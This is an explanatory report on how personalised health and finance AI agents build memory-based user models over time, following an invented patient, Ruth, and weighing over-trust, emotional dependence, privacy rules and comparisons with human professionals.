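# Long-term relationships with personalised specialist AI agents: how they form, and the risks of over-trust and dependence

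## What are personalised specialist agents, and what do trust and dependence mean here?

A personalised specialist agent is an AI system that advises or acts for one person in one field, such as health, money or personal problems, and keeps information about that person between conversations. In 2026 several large AI companies released such agents to the public. A user can now link medical records or bank accounts to a chatbot and ask it about them for months. Much as with a family doctor or financial adviser, the agent gathers more information about the user over time, and the user gets used to the agent. That familiarity may improve the advice, but it may also lead people to trust the agent more than it deserves, or to need it for comfort. Most of the evidence on these risks comes from studies that observed users of general chatbots for days or weeks. The agents released in 2026 are too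 new for anyone to have followed their users for years.

Ruth, an invented user, is 52, does the accounts for a school, and has rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. She sees her rheumatologist every four months. In January she connects her blood results to a health agent and asks what a raised liver value means for someone on methotrexate, her weekly drug. The agent gives a clear answer that matches what the clinic's nurse tells her two days later. By April she no longer has to explain her situation, because the agent's replies already take account of her drug, her dislike of injections and the bad nights that tend to come before a flare. In July the agent suggests having a blood test early, and the test finds a problem. In September she asks whether she can skip a dose before her niece's wedding, because the tablets make her sick, and she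 follows the agent's advice without ringing the clinic. By December she writes to it on most nights when the pain keeps her awake, partly to talk about her joints and partly to avoid waking her husband.

Nothing in that year is plainly a mistake. The July test did Ruth good. Whether the September decision was sensible depends on how well the agent handles questions about doses, and she has very few ways to find out.

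### Chatbots, specialist agents and companion apps

Ruth could have had many of the same experiences with a different kind of product. A general chatbot with memory, such as ChatGPT, takes questions on any subject and carries notes about its user from one conversation to the next. A specialist agent has a narrower job and usually better information for it, such as lab results or bank transactions. A companion app offers a character to talk to as a friend or partner, and any advice is incidental. A product's purpose determines what counts as failure. Ruth's agent fails if it gives her a wrong answer about methotrexate, while a companion app could harm a lonely user without saying anything false if talking to it took the place of seeing friends.

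In practice these categories overlap. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, builds products for particular fields on top of its general models, as Fortune (2026) noted when the company launched its health service. It had already done so for students and shoppers. Users also mix specialist and general use. OpenAI at first put health conversations in a separate space inside ChatGPT, but among people with access to it, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Health questions came up in the middle of other things, for example when someone looking for a recipe had an allergy. The company then changed the design so that, with the user's permission, ChatGPT can draw on connected health information in any conversation. People also talk about quarrels with a partner in the same window where they ask about a rash,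 and a health agent that answers at three in the morning also provides a kind of company.

It seems best to classify a system more by how a person uses it than by the provider's label. Someone who takes all her questions about her arthritis to an ordinary chatbot with memory has, for most purposes, a specialist agent. Findings about general chatbots should apply fairly well to specialist agents when they concern how a model answers, since the underlying model is often the same. They apply less well when connected records or how long the person has used the system might make a difference.

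### Launches and numbers of users

ChatGPT Health opened on January 7, 2026 to a small group from a waiting list. Users could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask how their cholesterol was changing or what to raise at an appointment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health or wellness each week, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gave the same number on June 18. On July 23, OpenAI began releasing the service to adults in the United States, including free users, and by then it put the weekly figure at more than 300 million. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reported that the release came a day after a lawsuit sought to block it.

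The number of users probably did not grow by 70 million in five weeks. The June figure looks like a repeat of January's. More importantly, both figures count everyone who asks ChatGPT a health question. The number of people who have connected their records would better measure how many have a specialist agent in the full sense. OpenAI's announcements don't include that number, but it must be much smaller.

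Personal finance products followed a similar course. On May 15 OpenAI released a preview of a finance service to American subscribers on its Pro plan, and on June 25 it added subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. The service lets ChatGPT read a user's balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not change anything in the accounts. More than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and similar topics, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). In November Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began offering paying American subscribers a test version of its own service, which also cannot move money. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) mentions a comparable feature in Google's Gemini.

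Surveys suggest more modest use than the companies' totals do. Gallup asked adults in the United States and Canada where they had sought financial guidance in the past year. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (2026), reports that three-quarters of Americans had sought some. Of those who had, 18% had used AI tools, compared with 73% who had done their own research on the internet and 32% who had gone to a professional adviser. In this group, AI use was somewhat more common among people under financial stress (21%) than among those who felt their finances were in order (15%). About one in four Gen Z adults and millennials had used AI, compared with 7% of baby boomers.

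On Gallup's own base, the 18% works out to 13 or 14% of all adults. InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (2026) presents the 18% as a share of all American adults, and the headline of Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) does much the same. The InvestmentNews article gives the sample as 5,075 Americans and 2,117 Canadians. Gallup ran the study with Edward Jones, a brokerage that sells the services of human advisers. "AI tools" here covers any chatbot, with or without memory or a linked account, so the survey shows that people ask AI about money but not how many keep an agent for the purpose.

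### How a language model uses what it is given

All of these agents run on a language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece by how likely it is to follow the text so far. The provider trains the model beforehand on a very large amount of writing, and the model does not ordinarily change when a customer talks to it. When Ruth sends a question, the provider's software assembles a text from the provider's instructions, any stored notes and records that seem relevant, the conversation so far, and her new message. The model continues that text, and the continuation is the answer. The model retains nothing afterwards. If an answer in April takes account of her dislike of injections, that is because the software saved a note in February and has now included it in the text. A fact missing from the text cannot affect the answer, however often Ruth has mentioned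 it, and an outdated note can distort one answer after another.

OpenAI's finance announcement shows how ChatGPT answers a request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months, with and without linked accounts. Without them, it gives advice that would suit almost anyone, such as cutting down on takeaway meals, cancelling subscriptions and selling things you no longer use. With them, it lists what the user spent between February 1 and May 9, including about $1,620 on dining and $1,250 on shopping. It then proposes monthly caps of $450 and $300 for those categories and estimates a possible saving of about $705 a month. The request was the same in both cases apart from a tag that calls up the accounts, but the text supplied alongside it was very different.

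### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Research on automation separates trusting an adviser from following one, though everyday speech treats them as nearly the same. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed studies of why people use or refuse automatic systems such as autopilots and factory controllers. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. Lee and See connect the two with a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

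When Lee and See wrote, the most widely used definition of trust came from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995. They defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Lee and See prefer to define trust as an attitude because intentions and actions also depend on workload, self-confidence and whether using the system is worth the effort. A researcher who infers trust from behaviour will mistake those influences for trust.

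Human financial advisers show that trust can be high while reliance is low. In the Gallup survey, 79% of American adults had at least some confidence in advisers' expertise, but only about a quarter had consulted one in the past year. Among people who sought guidance, 60% of the financially fulfilled used an adviser, compared with 14% of the financially stressed. Cost and access therefore seem likelier than doubt to explain the low use, although these figures are not conclusive.

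For the reverse case, suppose Ruth had been wary of her agent in September. The wedding is the next morning, the clinic is shut, and she feels ill. She may well do as the agent suggests while thinking it quite likely to be wrong. Something similar appears to be common with money. Only 3% of American adults told Gallup that they had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. Even if all of them had asked AI for guidance, at least three in four of the people who asked would have had less confidence than that. People who ask for guidance don't necessarily act on it, but JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn to AI* (2026) reports that 41% of AI users in Canada turn to it for financial advice and that 73% act on it.

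### When trust is too high

Over-trust means trusting an adviser more than the quality of its advice warrants. Over-reliance means acting on the advice more than its quality warrants. Both depend on how good the advice is, so strong trust in a very good adviser is justified, and nobody can identify over-trust without an independent measure of the advice's quality.

The savings plan in OpenAI's demonstration overstates how much the user would save. The listed spending covers 98 days, which puts dining at about $500 a month. A cap of $450 would therefore save about $50 a month, not the $150 to $250 given in the plan. The other categories have the same error to varying degrees, and all the caps together would save roughly $240 to $350 a month, half the advertised total or less. Spending might have risen sharply in the last few weeks, but the plan contains no mention of this. A user who sees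 her own transactions in a table has some reason to think the plan was worked out for her, and it was, but the sums are still wrong.

Lee and See call the match between trust and capability *calibration*, and they add two ideas that matter for a specialist. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between better and worse systems. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Ruth's agent may be excellent at explaining blood results and mediocre on missed doses. If she forms one general level of trust from the blood results, she will over-trust the agent about missed doses, even though her trust is about right on average. A provider's overall score does little to prevent this. OpenAI reports that the default model in its finance service scored 79 out of 100 on the company's own benchmark, but a customer cannot tell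 from that score which of her questions the model handles less well.

The basis of trust also changes as a relationship goes on. Lee and See distinguish trust based on performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its makers built it to do). They cite research on close personal relationships by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who argued that trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on a general faith in the other person. They also cite a study that found a similar progression in workers adapting to new technology. Ruth's year could fit this pattern, since in January she compared the agent's answer with the nurse's and by September she no longer checked. But that kind of faith concerns motives. The motives behind an agent are its provider's, and a long run of good answers about blood tests is weak evidence about them.

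It is uncertain how far this applies to Ruth. Lee and See drew largely on people who operated machinery, where errors often become obvious eventually. In one of their cases, a cruise ship's crew failed to notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. But a poor answer about a missed dose may make someone's health slightly worse over a winter without anyone ever tracing it back to the answer. The definitions still apply easily enough, but experience is much less likely to correct misplaced trust in advice than in machinery.

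### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence means needing the agent for comfort or company, so that a person is distressed to lose it or neglects other sources of support. It is separate from both trust and reliance. Someone can be miserable at losing an agent whose advice she never took, or follow an agent's budget to the dollar and feel nothing when the service closes. Frequent use does not prove dependence, since someone with a chronic illness has good reason to ask many questions. Ruth would miss having her medical history in one place, but that is a practical need rather than an emotional one.

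Her messages at night in December are harder to classify. If they help her sleep and she still tells her husband in the morning how bad the night was, they are a comfort, and probably a harmless one. If she has stopped telling him, or if a week's outage would leave her unable to cope with the nights, she meets the definition of dependence. The messages might read the same in both cases, so a provider that saw only the conversations could have trouble telling whether she was dependent.

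## How does an agent build up a model of its user?

A language model normally retains nothing between conversations, so a specialist agent depends on a *user model*, which is the information it stores or infers about its user and uses when it answers. Providers can build a user model in several ways, and ChatGPT combines most of them.

### Notes, summaries and searches

An agent's simplest source of information about its user is the current conversation. The software includes it with each new message, so the model can still use a fact from Ruth's first message when it answers her tenth. She decides what goes in, and she can scroll up and read all of it. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a very long conversation the software has to drop or shorten the oldest part. A new conversation starts empty.

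Memory entries are short written notes about the user that the software saves and gives to the model again in later conversations. For example, ChatGPT saved the note "User has rheumatoid arthritis", in Italian, for one of the real users studied in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI introduced these entries in April 2024 as "saved memories". While answering, the model can call a small program named "bio" to write, change or delete an entry. Sometimes the user has asked for this, but the model can also do it unasked when a detail looks useful for later.

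Notes of this kind go out of date, and anything the software did not write down is lost. OpenAI gave both reasons for moving to summaries that the software rewrites in the background, a process it calls "dreaming". *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the current version, describes software that goes through many past conversations and writes a new description of the user without being asked. Once July has passed, for example, the software changes a note about a July trip to Singapore to say that the user went there.

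OpenAI tested ChatGPT's new memory system on questions whose correct answers change over time. The score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The score for recalling facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and the score for following the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. For someone whose drugs and doses change, the score on time-sensitive questions probably matters most, and the system still failed about a quarter of that test. OpenAI's published examples concern travel, restaurants and camera equipment, so the failure rate for medical facts could be higher or lower.

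The software can also keep old conversations whole and search them when a question comes in. A common technique converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. If e(q) is the vector for the new question and e(p) the vector for an old passage, the software computes

sim(q, p) = e(q) · e(p) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(p)‖)

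which is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. It then copies the highest-scoring passages into the text that the model receives. OpenAI does not explain in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, its help page on the subject, whether ChatGPT searches in this way. It does explain that ChatGPT looks for old material only when this seems likely to improve the answer, and that there is no separate limit on how much history it can draw on.

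Retrieval preserves Ruth's own words, which a summary may distort, but it can miss an important passage that doesn't resemble the question. If Ruth once mentioned a stomach ulcer while asking for a soup recipe, a search prompted by a question about painkillers may not find that message.

### Connected records and personal training

An agent can get information about its user from connected records, such as those held by a hospital, a bank or a watch. Ruth decides whether to link a source, but after that new blood results arrive without her mentioning them, and the software picks out what seems relevant to each question. The same method is used in personal finance. On October 2, OpenAI extended linked financial accounts to free users in the United States, according to the Croatian edition of its release notes, *Napomene o izdanju* (2026).

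Records have the advantage that someone other than the agent wrote them, and Ruth can compare them with the clinic's copy. They still contain mistakes. When OpenAI launched its health service, it warned that a drug may stay on a patient's medication list after she has stopped taking it.

All the methods so far change the text that the model reads. A provider could instead change the model itself by training it on one user's preferences. It would collect pairs of answers and record which of each pair Ruth liked better. From these it would fit a score r, usually by assuming that

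P(Ruth prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It would then adjust the model's parameters, or a small extra set of parameters reserved for her, until the answers scored higher on r. Ruth would influence the result through every choice she made, but there would be no note for her to read. If the training had picked up a false idea about her, she could not find the line and delete it.

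None of the memory features that OpenAI describes for ChatGPT works this way. When customers allow it, the company uses their conversations to train the model that everyone shares.

### The update loop, and an error that stays

Apart from personal training, all of these methods fit one simple loop. Call the user model m and the latest conversation c. After the conversation,

new m = f(m, c)

where f is whatever the software does with the conversation, such as adding an entry, rewriting a summary or filing the transcript. When the next question q arrives,

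answer = g(q, new m)

where g is the language model together with the software that chooses which parts of m to show it. Connected records add a further input, since a new blood result can change m when no conversation has taken place.

This example follows three of Ruth's conversations and skips the ones in between. The agent's initial model of her, m₀, contains only her linked blood results. In January she asks about her raised liver value and mentions her weekly methotrexate tablets. The software adds an entry for the drug, which gives m₁. The entry is correct, and she doesn't have to explain her treatment again.

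In February Ruth complains that a vaccination has left her arm sore and says she hates needles. The software saves "Does not want injections", which gives m₂. She does dislike injections, but she never refused them and would happily give herself one every week to avoid the sickness the tablets cause. The agent's sympathetic reply contains no sign of the new entry.

In September, Ruth asks whether she can skip a dose before the wedding because the tablets make her sick. A rheumatologist might suggest methotrexate by injection, a common alternative for patients who cannot tolerate the tablets. The agent's answer, g(q, m₂), depends on her question, q, and its model of her, m₂. Because that model includes the February entry, the agent discusses the dose and does not mention injections. Ruth does not know that injections are an option, so nothing in the answer looks wrong to her.

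The software then computes m₃ = f(m₂, c₃). Nothing in the September conversation contradicts the entry, so the software keeps it and may even add to it. A rewritten summary could now record that Ruth prefers to stay on tablets despite nausea, and two separate conversations would seem to support this. The agent's answers are part of each conversation and already depend on m, so the software can treat the results of an earlier mistake as new evidence for it.

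An outdated fact is easier to catch. If the agent's memory still listed a drug that Ruth had stopped taking, the agent would eventually mention it and she would object. The February entry makes the agent avoid the one subject that would reveal the error. How often this happens is unknown. Studies of real memory entries have measured how many go beyond what users said, but not how long the mistaken ones last or how they affect later answers.

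### What ChatGPT saved about real users

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, to donate their ChatGPT histories. The users requested these under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Each user had held at least 100 conversations and had used ChatGPT actively for at least 90 days. The histories of 65 users contained memory entries, 2,050 in total, or about 32 for each of those users.

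To find out who had initiated the entries, the researchers searched the message before each one for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "save". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, so ChatGPT created the other 96% of entries unasked. The method may have missed some requests, because the search terms listed in the paper are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The result is a little hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in *Dreaming* that saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something.

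GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's own models, then classified what the entries contained. Given the GDPR's definitions, it found personal data in 28% of entries and data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health or religion, in 7%. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 English entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. That is weak support for GPT-4o's labels, because answering "no" for every entry in the full set would have matched them 72% of the time for personal data and 93% for the protected categories. The 28% and 7% figures are best read as rough estimates.

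The psychological classification was more reliable. GPT-4o checked each entry for seven kinds of mental state, including desires, intentions, emotions and beliefs, then made a second pass to remove labels that the entry did not support. It found at least one kind in 52% of entries. The two human raters agreed with each other 96% of the time and with the model 93% of the time. Of the entries with psychological information, 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, so most were less intimate than the term "psychological information" suggests. Others were very personal. One described a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family. Another recorded that a user "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT" because doctors were hard to reach and the user had little money.

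Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of entries were directly grounded in what users had said. However, they define this figure as the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, not as a share of entries, and that history includes earlier memory entries. The overlap was 63% when they compared entries only with the user's messages in the same conversation, and 47% when they used only the message that triggered the entry. Some of the rise to 84% must come from having more text to match, including stock phrases such as "User wants" that appear in many entries.

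A second test comes closer to measuring accuracy. GPT-4o rated how well the user's history supported each entry, and two of the researchers checked 50 of the ratings and agreed with about 94% of them. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana, which is probably true, but the user didn't say so.

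At those rates, someone with 32 entries would have about three with little or no support. Some of these are false alarms, because ChatGPT had taken the fact from an uploaded file, such as a CV, that the judging model did not have access to. The judging model could also have counted a mistaken entry as well supported if the entry repeated an older mistake, because the history included earlier entries. Ruth's supposed preference for tablets, for example, would count as well supported because of the February note.

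*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026) studied a larger and very different group. Users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their histories, which contained 7,051 memory updates from 766 people. Zaman and Hoque searched for requests for these updates in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. They found a request before 4.64% of updates, so 95.36% were unrequested. This is close to the earlier study's result, which suggests that Dash and colleagues' English search terms did not distort it much.

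The larger study is less clear about health because it gives two different counts. In the first, 2,899 entries (41%) contained health information. In the second, 5,760 of the 7,051 entries carried no health privacy risk, which leaves 1,291 (18%). The lower figure seems safer, because most of the higher count consists of details such as age and occupation, which the classifying model was supposed to include only when they gave context to a medical question. Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory disproportionately retains high-risk health information, but their numbers do not show this, since high-risk material made up 3.6% of both conversations and memory entries. They are more persuasive about passing symptoms. In one example, whose personal details they had altered, a question about a cough and fever became an entry about a "persistent" cough.

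Both studies concern a general chatbot, and their findings don't all apply equally to a specialist one. Someone who connects medical records to a health agent presumably expects it to remember health facts, so it is less troubling if the agent saves them without being asked. But a mistaken inference can do more damage in a note about treatment than in one about music. Both studies also cover ChatGPT's older list of saved entries, so it is uncertain how well they describe ChatGPT today. Zaman and Hoque report that the summary had replaced the list as the default by September and that, to their knowledge, users can no longer export their entries. Outside researchers would therefore struggle to repeat either study on the current system.

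### How Health in ChatGPT stores connected records

In January, OpenAI set up a separate space for health. Conversations there could draw on ordinary chats, but ordinary chats could not draw on health conversations, records, files or memories, according to *What is ChatGPT Health?*, an OpenAI help page from that period.

The version that OpenAI launched in July removed that barrier for users who give permission. Conversations from the earlier version did not carry over. According to *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the newer service, they remain in a separate project with its own memory.

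ChatGPT keeps a synced copy of the user's health records, which OpenAI protects with additional encryption. ChatGPT cannot change the originals at the clinic or in Apple Health. It also keeps a short profile of the user's current conditions, drugs and family history. She can edit this profile herself or ask ChatGPT to edit it during a conversation, and a confirmation then appears. ChatGPT may also send her an unrequested update when a new record arrives.

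What counts as permission has changed since the launch. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected records in an answer, and the user could agree once or permanently. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless she has changed it. That option comes after "Allow read actions" in the menu, so it presumably lets ChatGPT read her records without asking each time. She can still choose "Always ask".

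ChatGPT can create memories from conversations about synced medical records, though not directly from the records themselves. Suppose Ruth asks why her liver value has gone up. The answer will probably mention the value, and ChatGPT can then save a note about it. The note no longer depends on the record, so it can remain after she disconnects the clinic.

### What users can see, correct and delete

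OpenAI gives users a fair amount of control over their stored information, but the controls vary by type of storage. The table draws on the company's help pages on memory and health. Some options depend on the user's plan and country.

| Kind of storage | What the user can see | How she can correct it | What may remain after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | Each entry, where the older list is available | Edit or delete the entry | The original chat, and logs of the entry for up to 30 days |
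| Rewritten summary | A general description that may omit details | Type in a correction | The chats behind the summary |
| Old conversations | The full text | Tell ChatGPT that a detail is wrong or outdated | Any saved entry that came from the chat |
| Connected health records | The synced records and her health profile | Edit the profile, but not the clinic's record | Chats that mention the data, and synced copies for up to 30 days |

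To remove one fact completely, Ruth might have to disconnect the clinic, delete several conversations, and then check her saved entries and the summary. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but doesn't delete the fact. Turning memory off leaves the old conversations in place, and if she turns it on again, ChatGPT can build new memories from them. Even with memory off, OpenAI permits limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

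Ruth also cannot see everything that shapes an answer. ChatGPT may list sources below a reply, such as an old chat or a saved entry, but OpenAI cautions that the list can be incomplete. The summary may omit details that are less relevant, that the company considers unsuitable for it, or that come from sources ChatGPT does not display individually. She can ask the agent what it remembers about her, but its answer is also generated text and may have the same gaps.

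The older list was easier to inspect. "Does not want injections" would have had its own line, which she could have found and deleted. A summary might reduce it to half a sentence about her treatment preferences, or omit it. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer who had relied on the explicit entries to configure how ChatGPT worked called the change "really disruptive". OpenAI lets some users switch back, but the summary probably handles outdated facts better, so they have to choose between a user model that is easier to check and one that stays more current.

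### Who protects the user model

A user model may contain the same facts as a medical file, but American law treats the two differently. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers data held by certain organisations, such as healthcare providers and insurers, but not data shared with a consumer chatbot, as Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). When Ruth's clinic holds her blood results, HIPAA restricts what the clinic may do with them. Once she has copied them to the agent, what happens to that copy depends mostly on the rules of the company that provides the agent.

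In January, Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time. The first claim goes slightly too far, because OpenAI acknowledges that health privacy laws in Washington state and Nevada may apply to some of the information. But OpenAI did change its terms within the year.

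In July, OpenAI promised not to train its main models on connected records, or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's training setting. Under its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, OpenAI still does not train on the synced data or use them to target advertisements. But it may now use conversations that refer to the data, and content derived from the data, to help improve its models. OpenAI's help page on Health from the same autumn still contains the older promise, so a user who read only that page would be misled. Since a useful health conversation tends to repeat what is in the record, the exception covers much of what a patient would want to keep private. She can prevent this use by turning off model improvement in her settings.

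OpenAI is more cautious with its professional customers than with consumers, who may discuss health information with the newer form of memory turned on. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product for medical organisations, this kind of memory is off by default. An administrator can make it available, but OpenAI tells staff not to enter patients' health information when they use it, because its HIPAA contracts do not cover the feature.

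Users can also limit what the software learns by rewording their questions. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a question so that it reveals less about the person. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. They tested it on about 36 questions that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. Human raters judged nearly all the new versions more private, and the answers still useful in about nine cases out of ten. This could work well for general questions to a chatbot, but it would help Ruth much less in September, because whether she can safely skip a dose depends on the details the tool would remove.

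## How far does the comparison with a human expert hold?

Ruth tells both her agent and her rheumatologist about her drugs and her bad nights because she cannot work out for herself whether it is safe to skip a dose of methotrexate. Philosophers and economists have studied when it is reasonable to depend on doctors, lawyers and accountants, and how that dependence goes wrong. Much of their work applies to a specialist agent. But a good deal of Ruth's protection at the clinic comes from the rules that govern her doctor rather than from his knowledge, and it is much less clear what provides that protection when she relies on an agent.

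### Believing what one cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that it can be rational to believe an expert whose reasons one cannot check. Suppose the rheumatologist has evidence that a certain dose is safe for Ruth, and Ruth has none. If she has good reasons to believe that he has good reasons for thinking the dose is safe, she has a good reason to think so too. This holds even if she could never do the research herself, judge its quality, or understand it if he explained it. If she insisted on thinking everything through for herself, most of her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. Hardwig holds that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the problem and make her own diagnosis.

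In Hardwig's view, Ruth's reasons are evidence that her doctor knows what he is talking about, not evidence about the drug. Other philosophers object that an expert's opinion is itself evidence. On either view, Ruth's belief is only as good as her grounds for thinking her doctor competent.

For a rheumatologist those grounds are easy to find. Hardwig defines experts by the sustained and systematic inquiry behind their views, not by whether the views are true. Ruth can learn that her doctor trained for years and that other doctors send him patients. She is then relying on more experts, as Hardwig admits, and the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. A language model has not examined patients or run trials. It produces its answers from what other people wrote, so it is more like a well-read go-between than the person at the end of the chain. Its answers need not be worse for that,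 since a family doctor also relies on other people's studies. But Ruth needs some reason to think that the agent reports the experts' findings correctly. A record of accurate answers to questions like hers would provide one, but she has no such record for questions about missed doses.

Hardwig allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert if they suspect the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments directly. Ruth cannot test the agent's arguments this way, so she has more reason than a pharmacologist to care who profits from its answers.

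### Trust as accepted vulnerability

Hardwig's argument is mainly about knowledge, but Ruth also needs her adviser to mean well. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from relying on them. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily habits, but he would not have let them down if he had slept in one day. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability", meaning that we do not expect another person to harm us through malice or indifference, although they could. She later explained in her *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) that people can accept this vulnerability without deliberately choosing to. That fits Ruth, who stopped checking the agent's answers against the nurse's without ever deciding to. Baier's definition is narrower than Lee and See's, which requires only an expectation that the system will help.

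Baier goes on to describe trust as letting someone look after a thing one values, with some freedom to decide how. Ruth cannot give her rheumatologist exact instructions because she doesn't know the right treatment. But that freedom also makes it easy for an expert who has been careless, or has acted against Ruth's interests, to pass the result off as an honest judgement that turned out badly. The freedom also has limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond the job, even if the intention was kind.

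She also proposes a test of whether a relationship of trust is morally sound. The relationship is bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of that reliance. A doctor who relies on Ruth's wish to get better passes, because Ruth can know this and still want to get better. A provider would fail if its income depended on customers not noticing how attached they had become.

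### Credence goods

Economists use the term *credence goods*, which Darby and Karni introduced in 1973, for services that the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. A shopper can inspect a coat before buying it and can judge a wine by drinking it. But if Ruth's joints improve on an expensive drug, she can't tell whether a cheaper one would have worked as well. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways in which a seller can exploit this: providing too little (undertreatment), providing more than the customer needs (overtreatment), or charging for work not done (overcharging). They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier, but the result is what one would expect if informed patients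 were harder to overtreat.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, give a version of the standard model with simple numbers. Half the customers have a big problem and half have a small one, and only the expert can tell which. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem. A cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, who can also stay away and receive 1.6. With no rules, a selfish expert always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher of the two advertised prices, p. The customer's expected gain is

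0.5 × (10 − p) − 0.5 × p = 5 − p

Prices are whole numbers, so customers come only if the price is 3 or less. At a price of 3, the customer gains 2 on average and the expert earns 1, but every big problem remains unsolved. If the law makes the expert solve whatever problem the customer has, competition brings the price to 5, the customer gains 5, and the expert still earns 1 on average.

In theory, it should also be enough for customers to see which treatment they received, because they could then choose an expert who makes the same profit on both treatments and so has no reason to pick the wrong one. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested these ideas in a laboratory with 936 people playing customers and sellers. Liability made a large difference, but letting customers see the treatment made little or none. Competition lowered prices, but it made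 the market more efficient only if sellers were also liable.

Reputation had little effect either. In the experiment, reputation meant that customers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before, but they did not know how the seller had treated anyone else. Ruth is in much the same position with her agent. She has a year of experience with it, but that is poor protection in a market for credence goods, because she can't tell which of its past answers were good.

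### What makes dependence on a professional tolerable

Ruth cannot tell a real expert from a convincing fake, but licensing examiners can, and they assess doctors on her behalf. In many places, a complaint can also lead to a review of a doctor's conduct. In Germany, for example, doctors need a licence to practise, and patients can complain to the medical chamber or another authority (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*).

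A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in the interest of someone who depends on one's expertise or power. It deals with the freedom that Baier describes by setting the purpose for which a rheumatologist, for example, must use his judgement, since no contract could list what he should do in every situation. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) quotes a definition that includes respecting the patient's autonomy, explaining the options, and not abandoning her before she has had time to find another doctor. Some rules remove the temptation instead. Many countries separate prescribing from dispensing so that doctors earn nothing by prescribing more. A study cited by Dulleck and colleagues found that in Japan, where doctors often did both, prescriptions varied with the profit on each drug.

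Confidentiality makes it safer for Ruth to mention things that embarrass her, or that an employer or insurer could use against her. If she left them out, the advice would probably be worse. Limits on personal involvement also protect the advice. A doctor can be warm, but professional codes discourage or forbid romances and business dealings with patients. Such ties could impair his judgement, and a patient who needs his help may find it hard to refuse him.

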